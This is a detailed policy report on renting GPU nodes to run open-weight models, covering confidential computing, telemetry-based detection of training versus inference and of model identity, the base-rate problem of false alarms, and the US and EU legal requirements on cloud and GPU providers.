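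3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes measurements of the firmware, the kernel and other software. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint, and changing the software changes it.
4. The renter sends a random number and asks for proof of what is running. The machine returns a signed statement, called a quote, containing the measurements and the random number. The signature depends on keys from the chip's manufacturer, so the host can't forge it, and the random number shows that the quote isn't an old one.
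5. The renter's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. If they match, it sends the prompts, or the key to any encrypted files. If they don't, it sends nothing.

The last two steps are called remote attestation. Without them, a dishonest host could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the renter it was confidential.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a version for companies that want to keep their weights secret. Such a company distributes encrypted weights, and a key server releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. A renter running an open-weight model can skip the weight encryption and download the public weights inside the protected machine. The renter gains privacy for their prompts, the replies and any version of the model they have fine-tuned.

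The protection doesn't slow the model down much. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, on the AI company Cohere's confidential service, calls the effect "modest", because the GPU calculates and reads its own memory at the usual speed. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the processor and the GPU.

### What it hides and what stays visible

Confidential computing protects the contents of files and memory inside the virtual machine. Prompts and replies stay private too if the renter's device encrypts them and only the protected machine can decrypt them. NVIDIA says the host's administrators, data-centre staff and support workers shouldn't be able to see the weights or the decrypted memory.

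The platform still has the account and payment records. Cohere acknowledges that it and its infrastructure suppliers can see how busy the machines are, when requests arrive and how much data they contain. They can also see the model's name, because Cohere's system uses it to route each request. A renter who runs a private server inside a confidential machine needn't reveal the name in this way, but the timing of requests and the volume of data would still be visible.

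NVIDIA warns that the protection doesn't cover flaws in the inference engine or a program that writes prompts to a log. It also doesn't cover side channels (indirect clues such as how long an operation takes) or physical attacks on the hardware. Lium once told customers that a host couldn't read the encrypted memory "even with physical access". NVIDIA's more cautious position is safer to rely on, particularly for a peer-owned machine, because the owner can open the case and work on it undisturbed.

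The host can still switch the machine off, so a platform could stop a customer it suspected of misuse, but it couldn't check its suspicion by reading the prompts. Cohere tells customers that if someone compelled it to hand over their prompts, it would have no readable text to produce, which would help criminals as well as legitimate customers such as hospitals.

### Where renters can get it in 2026

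Lium offers confidential computing on an ordinary rental marketplace. It labels machines that support it "CVM-enabled", short for confidential virtual machine, and tells renters to assume that the host can access anything on a machine without the label. Renters can check the attestation quote themselves, but Lium notes that the measurements "cover the node, not your image", so they show that the host is running the expected system software but don't verify the container the renter adds.

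Lium's *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)*, a guide for hosts, includes instructions for putting all eight H100s or H200s in a node into one confidential machine. Eight H200s are enough for DeepSeek-R1 in its original form. The guide also covers B300s, eight of which could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a renter would need to find a host offering such a node with the label. Hosts have a financial reason to set up confidential machines, because verified ones are among the three ways an idle eight-GPU node can keep earning money from Lium.

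Cohere's service, which was in beta in 2026, offers similar protection for a model API. It suits a company that wants to keep its prompts private and is willing to use one of the models Cohere supports.

In their security guides, RunPod and Vast.ai recommend Secure Cloud and encryption for sensitive work and don't mention confidential computing. RunPod's standard machines would need some changes to offer it the way Lium does. In its guide, Lium tells hosts to turn on the IOMMU, a hardware feature that controls which parts of memory a device can reach. RunPod's specification requires data-centre partners to turn it off on servers that don't run virtual machines.

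## Telling from outside which model is running

A platform or host that never opens a customer's files can still measure how much power the GPUs draw, how much memory they use, how much data arrives and when the machine is busy. In tests, researchers could usually tell from these measurements whether a GPU was doing AI work, and whether it was training a model or running one. Identifying the model is harder, and the measurements reveal very little about what the customer uses it for.

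### Early work on sorting workloads

Workload classification means using measurements of a machine to sort its computing jobs by type. Some of the early interest came from operators of shared supercomputers who wanted to use them more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues released recordings of 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks on an MIT cluster. Seven sensor readings from each GPU covered its activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. The challenge was to identify which of 26 networks a job was training from 60 seconds of readings. Their best attempt was right 93% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

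That attempt used a minute from the middle of each job. With the first minute, the same method reached only 82%, possibly because most jobs start by loading data, whichever network they go on to train. The test may also have been easier than it looks. One job can use several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings, and recordings of the same job may have ended up in both the training set and the test set.

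Two years later, Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies use similar methods to help regulate AI. Billing records already show how many GPUs a customer has rented and for how long. In six interviews, providers told them that companies often also collect more detailed measurements to improve their services. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier built on the MIT data that was 95% accurate across ten network designs, but warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Researchers had also mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and real customers are more varied.

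They had in mind customers who rent tens of thousands of chips to train a new model. So few customers do this that a company could ignore almost everyone else before classifying anything. Someone running an open-weight model on a single node has the same hardware as many other customers, so a platform can't use the size of the rental to rule most of them out.

### Is it AI work?

The hardware and the first download often show whether a customer is running a language model. Someone who rents eight B300s and downloads 1,560 GB from Hugging Face almost certainly plans to run one. Renting cheaper GPUs is weaker evidence, because people also use them for rendering, simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

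Power draw helps with the ambiguous cases. *Minos* (2026) compares a Llama model answering prompts with LSMS, a scientific program, on the same type of AMD GPU. The GPU's power draw spiked throughout the Llama run but stayed near idle for most of the LSMS run, with occasional very large spikes.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on a larger scale in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into non-AI work, training and inference (running a trained model) with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU, so the result may not carry over to a much larger model spread across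 eight GPUs.

This kind of detection could help platforms enforce their bans on mining.

### Is it training or inference?

Inference passes data forward through the network to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Gargiulo and Kulp found the weight update the easiest part to recognise. The GPU mostly waits for its memory during the update, so its power draw becomes quieter.

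Training on many GPUs also makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall regularly, because the GPUs all calculate, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such steady cycle, because the engine keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, they tested it on simulated power readings, and any other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. When they simulated operators trying to hide their training, the detector still caught the best-disguised training at least 87% of the time over a full day.

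*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for a rental platform because its method needs no extra equipment. It uses nine once-a-second readings that NVIDIA's GPUs report through standard software, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the processor. RunPod already requires its data-centre partners to install a tool that collects similar readings. The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, some of them on nodes of eight, and the inference runs included DeepSeek-R1. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the best-disguised training.

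A platform could also ask customers to declare what they will run and then check that they run nothing else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a very small model. The monitor caught every episode of hidden training in a day of recordings and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. When Kimpson left prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. A renter who tried three inference engines in one evening could easily set off alarms without doing anything wrong.

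Telling training from inference matters a great deal for rules about training, but it helps much less with misuse of open-weight models, because running a model is inference whether the purpose is good or bad. A short training run followed by inference could mean that someone was removing a model's refusals, but a law firm adapting a model to its own contracts would produce the same sequence.

### Which model is it?

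Memory use can be a misleading clue to which model is running. Engines such as vLLM normally reserve most of a GPU's memory at start-up to leave room for the key-value cache, so even a small model can appear to fill a large GPU.

The size of the download is a better clue. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) lists the exact file sizes of four small open-weight models, all quantised in the same format. The closest two, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-4-E4B, take up 5.63 GB and 5.34 GB, so even a rough count of the bytes would tell them apart. Identifying a model by size gets harder across the thousands on Hugging Face, many of which come in several quantised versions, because many files will be nearly the same size.

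In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recovered details of a model's architecture, such as its layers, from GPU power and temperature readings. In *Peering inside the black-box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, measured several metres away. *PAGE404* (2026) reports identifying language models from the traces they leave while loading, with 72% accuracy across different cloud providers.

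Collecting more detailed measurements can slow a job too much to be practical. sept-usc's *Wave*, a research tool published on GitHub, reads a GPU's internal performance counters to check whether a model is larger or smaller than its operator claims. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but that collecting the counters adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. A one-minute job would take at least 13 minutes, a delay that customers would notice.

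Analyzing encrypted network traffic identified models most accurately. A model sends its reply in pieces as it writes, so the size and timing of the packets depend partly on the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models 100 times. Their classifier picked the right model 97.7% of the time without reading any of the text.

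That figure probably overstates what a host could do. The classifier had only ten candidates, and the researchers held the prompt fixed when they tested it. A real host wouldn't know the prompt, and the model might not be among the ten, in which case the classifier would still pick one of them.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a public collection of power recordings from models in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, sampled about ten times a second and labelled by GPU type and precision. Researchers could use it to test how well power draw alone identifies a model, including whether it distinguishes two models of the same size.

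### A node that loads 671 GB

Suppose a host sees about 671 GB of data arrive on a node of eight H200s, after which the GPUs run in short bursts.

Bursts of power use suggest inference with few users. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows this pattern in measurements of a small Llama model on an H100. Power jumps when a request arrives, stays up while the model writes, and drops when the answer is finished. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) also describes GPUs swinging between idle and nearly full power as requests come in. If requests arrive one at a time, the host could count them and estimate how long each answer was.

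The download size matches DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, but it also fits other models:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 671 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 | 675 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 5.4 | 671 GB |
| Any model with 335 billion parameters | 16 | 670 GB |

The host can't tell R1 from Mistral Large 3 by the 4 GB difference in their sizes. R1's add-on module alone would add about 14 GB to its download, and the inference engine and other software can add several more gigabytes.

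DeepSeek built R1 by further training the base version of V3, so the two have the same layers and the same number of parameters. R1's long reasoning keeps the GPUs busy for longer, so short bursts of GPU activity point slightly towards V3. But a simple question to R1 could take as long as a request for a long essay from V3.

Fine-tuned copies are even harder to distinguish. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but normally not how many there are, how they are arranged or how much space each takes up. A copy of R1 retrained to stop refusing requests is therefore the same size as the original and does the same number of calculations for each token. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that even summaries of the weights have a similarity above 0.99 between fine-tuned models and their base models in four families. An exact comparison of the files would reveal the change, but that requires reading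 the customer's disk.

Network traffic may be an exception, because a fine-tuned model can write longer or shorter answers than the original. Pouryousef and colleagues tested ten models, including a base version of Qwen3 14B and a model fine-tuned from it. Their classifier scored 97.7% overall. It could have scored at most 90% if it couldn't tell those two apart, so it must usually have done so. But base models haven't been trained to answer questions the way most chat models do, so this pair probably differs more than most. A refusal-stripped copy should answer ordinary questions much like its original.

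A platform doesn't need any of these methods if the renter typed the model's name into its template. The model's name on Hugging Face will often distinguish a modified copy from the original when power and memory readings can't.

### What is it being used for?

The GPU does the same kind of calculation whatever the question is about, so power draw shows roughly how long the answer took and little else.

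Encrypted traffic also reveals a little about the prompt. With the model held fixed, Pouryousef and colleagues could tell which of six types a prompt belonged to 76.7% of the time, against 17% for guessing. The types included summarisation, code generation and technical explanation. There were only ten prompts of each type, so the classifier may have partly learned those particular prompts. The types are also so broad that requests for a payroll program and a computer virus would both count as code generation.

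The work of a team of AI agents is easier to infer from network traffic, because each kind of task produces its own pattern of messages. The same researchers identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was working on. A host could see this traffic on its network only if the agents and the model ran on different machines. Even then, it might learn that a team was fixing bugs without learning whose software it was.

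Heim and colleagues concluded that checking finer details, such as which dataset a customer used, almost always requires access to the customer's code or data. They considered direct access unacceptable and hoped that confidential computing would one day let customers prove particular facts without revealing the rest.

A platform that knew which model a customer was running would still not know the customer's purpose. A security researcher testing a model modified to remove its refusals could load the same file as a criminal. Someone planning a crime might also choose the original, which will answer many questions that are harmless when almost anyone else asks them. Banning the modified copy would therefore block the researcher's tests without keeping the criminal from using the original.

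### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose someone nevertheless built a detector for harmful use. As an illustration, suppose a platform handles 100,000 rentals, ten of them harmful, and the detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

One percent of the 99,990 harmless rentals is about 1,000, so the platform gets about 1,010 alarms, of which only ten are real. A rental that sets off an alarm has about a 1% chance of being harmful, even though the detector classifies 99% of all rentals correctly. At half an hour per alarm, checking them all would take one employee about 505 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

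The false-alarm rate matters so much because harmful rentals are so rare:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 3.06% | 3,060 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.06% rate on a much easier task, recognising training. For even half of its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one harmless rental in 10,000.

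A detector that runs continuously has more chances to be wrong. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 rentals of four hours each would produce about 45,000 alarms. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but the true rate would have to be far lower for a platform to investigate every alarm.

Two detectors would probably make related mistakes, which limits how much combining them would reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless rentals and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about one harmless rental in 10,000. But an honest security researcher with an unusual model and odd working hours might well set off both for the same reasons.

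A detector this inaccurate could still be useful if the response to an alarm were mild. It would narrow 100,000 rentals to 1,010, and emailing an innocent customer to ask what a project is for does little damage. Closing every flagged account would cut off about 100 harmless customers for each harmful one.

The calculation also changes when there is already reason for suspicion. If the police had narrowed an investigation to 20 accounts, one of them guilty, the same detector would be expected to flag the guilty one and, on average, only 0.19 innocent ones. An alarm would then be right about 84% of the time.

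## What the law requires of companies that rent out GPUs

US law does not require RunPod or Vast.ai to verify the identity of someone who rents a node for an evening. In 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed identity checks on foreign customers, but the proposal appears to have stalled. The department's newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, targets Chinese companies that rent hundreds of chips at a time. Several older laws apply to every platform, but most require action only after the platform learns that something is wrong.

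### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends US export controls to some rentals of AI chips. The bureau (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides which technologies may be exported. It already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around that requirement by using data centres in third countries.

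The rule controls the chips, not the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export or re-export an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to certain customers. Those customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious signs.

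A data centre also needs a licence for chips it already has if it later starts supplying significant computing to these customers. Its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer has to apply. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS considers each application individually. Recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

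The rule covers data-centre GPUs such as the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Morrison Foerster explains that the chips remain covered inside a foreign-made server, however small a part of the server they are.

It is less clear whether the rule covers data centres inside the United States. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section refers to data centres "wherever located". The rule seems more likely to cover only overseas data centres, because a US company that sells a chip to another US company for use in Texas isn't exporting anything.

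Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with a US headquarters are exempt if someone files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The licence requirement could make it harder for a Singaporean host to buy a node of B300s and list it on a marketplace, but it doesn't stop anyone from renting a node that is already there.

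BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and can still change it. Nvidia has already warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese companies were legal.

### How much computing is significant

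The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that export rules use to compare chips:

> TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. The table uses NVIDIA's published speeds and RunPod's prices in late November 2026.

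| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to reach 12 million | Hourly cost at RunPod's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | $3,300 |
| H200 | 15,800 | About 760 | $4,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 333 | $2,700 |
| B300 | 54,000 | About 222 | $2,000 |

Eight B300s, which are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, come to 432,000 TPP, or less than 4% of the threshold. RunPod's default spending limit of $80 an hour keeps new customers far below the threshold.

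A data centre could still reach the threshold by serving many small customers. If 28 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent one B300 node in the same building, together they use 12.1 million TPP, but each uses less than half a million. The rule's summary refers to supplying "companies", which suggests adding the customers together, but its background section refers to "an entity", which suggests counting each one separately. The difference matters a lot to a marketplace, because nearly all its customers are small.

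Operators must also add up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A serverless service that sends each request to whichever site has a free GPU seems closer to that description than a platform where the renter picks one machine in one place.

### What it means for small rentals

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls the customer. Neither the rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's account of it mentions checking the identity of a person who rents a single node.

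Many hosts can ignore this rule because they are too small to supply 12 million TPP. This includes a hobbyist with four gaming cards, and even a data centre with 100 B300s unless it is linked to others. A large data centre that rents to the public can't tell how close it is to the threshold without knowing where its customers have their headquarters, and it may have to ask even small customers.

RunPod's data-centre partners own the chips, but RunPod has the records of who rents them, which makes compliance awkward. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a partner probably can't treat RunPod, a US company, as its only customer. The partner would have to get the information from RunPod, which would have to ask its renters. For ordinary customers, the most likely effect is an extra question at sign-up about where their company or its parent is based.

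A company trying to evade the rule could lie, and catching the lie would take an ownership check.

### Chinese companies and offshore rentals

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could generally rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export rules don't cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Renting out a chip this way wasn't an export because the customer never received the chip. The new rule narrows this position but doesn't abandon it.

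The rules on buying chips were much stricter than those on renting them. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the buying rules also apply to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy a GPU there, but could rent the same GPU from a local company without one.

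Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known case. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to Stan. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Johnson puts its reported deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. If spent entirely on accelerators at around $38,000 each, that would buy more than 300,000, hundreds of times the new threshold.

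These are still suspicions. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have broken export law at any time in the past few years, but renting them to a Chinese company while they stayed in Singapore would generally have been legal until November 2026.

Regulators had already tried to cover part of this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It told IaaS providers to ask, in some cases, whether a customer planned to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if necessary. Providers that didn't ask risked aiding and abetting a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

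One export rule requires know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people who use computing remotely. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for selling H200s to China, under conditions published in the Federal Register. The buyer needs KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and BIS gets a list of remote users. The requirement applies to buyers of chips for China, so a student who rents an H200 from RunPod in Texas doesn't face these checks.

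None of these measures addresses an individual misusing a model. Export controls depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. The November rule covers a Chinese company that trains a harmless translation model on 1,000 rented H200s, but not a US resident who asks a model on a single node how to make a poison. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons, but it is concerned with foreign militaries and intelligence services that have access to large data centres.

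### The stalled proposal on customer identity

The 2024 proposal deals much more directly with who is renting a single node. It grew out of concern about foreign hackers, who often rent US servers to attack US targets because the traffic looks domestic and they can abandon a server before investigators trace it. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US IaaS providers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models.

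The department published a proposed rule covering both in January 2024. Each provider would have had to:

- work out which of its customers were foreign;
- collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses;
- verify the customer's identity, and that of a company's beneficial owners;
- keep the records for two years after the account closed;
- describe its procedures to the department every year.

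Providers with a good enough anti-abuse programme could have asked for an exemption. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts from particular countries or customers.

The proposal had no minimum size and covered any service, including free trials, on which customers could run software they chose. A RunPod Pod clearly fits that description. A model API fits it less well because the provider has already chosen the software. Under the proposal, a student in France who rented one gaming card for an hour would have had to prove their identity, but the November rule wouldn't affect them.

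US customers would have avoided the full check, but a provider would have needed some way to tell that they were American, which an email address and a payment card don't reliably show. Some providers might have found it simpler to ask everyone for ID.

The part about AI training would have had little effect on people who run open-weight models. A provider would have filed a report only when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

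In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation didn't affect his own 2021 order, so the department could still finalize the identity-check rule. It doesn't appear to have done so, and the proposal isn't binding until it does. The November rule is based on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and covers different customers, so it doesn't replace the proposal.

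### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export-control law to remote access, so that BIS could regulate renting a chip much as it regulates shipping one. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate doesn't appear to have passed it. Morales's mid-November article mentions a bill still pending in the Senate, which may be this one.

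BIS's November rule already does part of what the bill proposes. The bill would still make a difference, because the rule applies only when somebody exports or transfers a chip. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 GPUs that have never left Virginia, it is hard to see what has been exported. A law about remote access itself could cover that rental, and it would also strengthen BIS's position if a data-centre company challenged the November rule in court.

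The Cloud Security Act, from June 2026, is the only one of these measures that deals directly with providers who suspect a customer of misuse. It would let them voluntarily report their suspicions to the government.

Platforms already have some freedom to report customers to the government, but the law limits it. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that offer computing to the public may give the government without a legal order, except in cases such as when somebody's life is in danger or the customer has agreed. A platform that sees a customer planning a murder can therefore call the police, but staff who merely think a workload looks odd may reasonably worry that reporting it would break the law.

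Clearer permission would help those staff, but it wouldn't give them any more to report.

### State laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but neither law requires GPU platforms to identify their renters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers.

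An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to collect identifying information from any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would also have had to ask whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

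Even that bill would not have applied to someone who only wanted to run K3.1 Pro. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's current law. A node of eight B300s performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second at full speed, so it would take 88 years to reach that threshold.

### Sanctions

US companies may not do business with people or companies on the Treasury's sanctions lists, or with most customers in a few embargoed places such as Iran, North Korea and Crimea. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. The Treasury can fine a company even if it breaks these rules by accident.

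The law doesn't prescribe how to screen customers, but a company that screens them badly can be penalized. In 2020 Amazon paid about $134,500 to settle a case over orders from sanctioned people and places. Its software had missed some of them because of simple spelling variations, such as "Krimea" for Crimea.

A GPU platform that relies on renters' declarations takes a similar risk. If someone in Iran rents from RunPod by claiming to live in Turkey and paying in cryptocurrency, RunPod has probably still broken the ban, although the Treasury would treat it more leniently than a company that knew where the renter was. Many companies therefore also block internet addresses from embargoed countries.

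### Child sexual abuse material and requests from the police

A US company that offers computing or communications services to the public must report any child sexual abuse material it knows about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. GPU platforms almost certainly count, because the definition includes services that store or process data for customers. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first offence, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Companies must keep what they report for a year.

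The law explicitly doesn't require companies to search for this material, so platforms can rely on complaints.

Police can also require a platform to hand over records. With a subpoena, they can get a customer's name, address, payment method, connection times and internet addresses. They generally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of files. The platform only has to produce what it holds, which may not include the customer's real name.

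Investigators can ask a platform to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request once. This could save logs that the platform would otherwise delete, if investigators ask in time.

### The EU's rules for hosting services

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to any service that stores information for its customers and targets people in the EU, even if the company providing it is based elsewhere. The Act gives cloud computing as an example.

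The law's notice-and-action rules require a platform to have an electronic form or similar system through which anyone can report illegal content. If someone reports that a chatbot on a rented node is publishing illegal images, the platform has to consider the report carefully and tell that person what it decides. If it removes the content or suspends the renter, it generally has to give the renter its reasons. If it ignores a clear and well-supported report, it can become liable for the content.

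The Act also requires a platform to tell the police when it learns something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, so it could cover a renter using a model to plan an attack. But the duty applies only if the platform comes across the evidence, and the Act bars EU governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their customers store.

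The Act requires marketplaces where consumers can buy from businesses to check sellers' identities by collecting each seller's name, contact details, payment details and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. If Vast.ai counts as such a marketplace in the EU, it would have to do this for hosts that are businesses. Small marketplaces are exempt. The Act requires no comparable check on renters, and the platforms also check hosts more closely than renters.

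### Four rentals

The table applies these rules to four renters or platforms. The third column shows what would apply if the Department of Commerce had adopted its 2024 proposal unchanged.

| Rental | Identity check required now? | Under the 2024 proposal? | Does the November rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US resident, node in the US | No | Only to establish that the renter is American | No |
| US resident, foreign host's machine | No | Only to establish that the renter is American | Not because of this renter |
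| Individual in China, one node on a US platform | No, but sanctions rules apply | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Non-US platform | Depends on local law | Only if it resells a US provider's service | Yes, if it supplies enough computing to covered companies |

Under US law, a US resident can rent a node in Texas and run DeepSeek-R1 without showing a passport. The same is true of a copy retrained to stop refusing requests. The renter is still responsible for any crime they commit with either model.

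If the same person rents a machine in Czechia, the platform has to make sure it isn't paying a sanctioned host. Export law may also affect the renter. It doesn't restrict published weights, but it does restrict some unpublished technical information. If an aerospace engineer uploads controlled drawings to the Czech machine and asks a model to check them, the engineer may have exported the drawings. Data that stays encrypted from end to end is exempt, but an ordinary inference engine has to decrypt data to process it. RunPod's default region is "any", so an engineer who accepts the default could send the drawings abroad without noticing.

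The US has no general embargo on China, so RunPod may rent a node to a hobbyist in Shanghai who isn't on a sanctions list. The November rule refers to companies, and a single node is far below its threshold anyway. If the renter works for a Chinese company, the node may count towards the data centre's total. A renter in Iran could be barred even if they used far less computing.

A platform based in Finland follows EU law, including the Digital Services Act, but it can still need a US licence because the November rule applies to the chips wherever they are. Renting 800 H200s in Helsinki to a Chinese company would put it over the threshold, even though neither company is American and the chips never move. The US has limited means of enforcing this against a company with no US business, mainly by restricting future exports to it. That is a serious deterrent for a data centre that wants to buy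 Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for one content to keep renting out the chips it has.

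## The case for checking renters, premise by premise

The main proposals for stricter identity checks on GPU customers come from researchers who wanted governments to know who was training powerful new models. Renting a node for an evening to run a finished model is very different from training a new one, so checking the people who do it needs a separate argument.

### What Egan and Heim proposed

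Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, asked the US government to make cloud companies identify the customers who use the most computing power. At the time, export controls restricted Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim also worried that future models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

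Egan and Heim's scheme would apply once a customer had used about as much computing as it took to train a leading model of the day, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could keep a running total for each customer without looking at any code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

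The proposed check is designed for companies. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would verify these details against official registers, ask what the computing was for, and watch for usage that didn't fit the answer. It would also report high-risk customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

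Egan and Heim explicitly leave out inference, though they say overseeing it might be useful later. They acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. But they decided against a threshold low enough to cover every model, because it would "capture too much information to be useful" and burden the industry.

One of Egan and Heim's recommendations would cover small renters. The Department of Commerce was already working on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, so Egan and Heim suggest combining that scheme with their own, with "light touch KYC" for everyone and full checks above the threshold. They don't explain what the light version would involve.

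### Four roles for cloud companies

Heim and Egan developed the idea with six co-authors in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives cloud companies four roles:

- **Security:** protecting model weights and customers' data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** storing information about who used how much computing.
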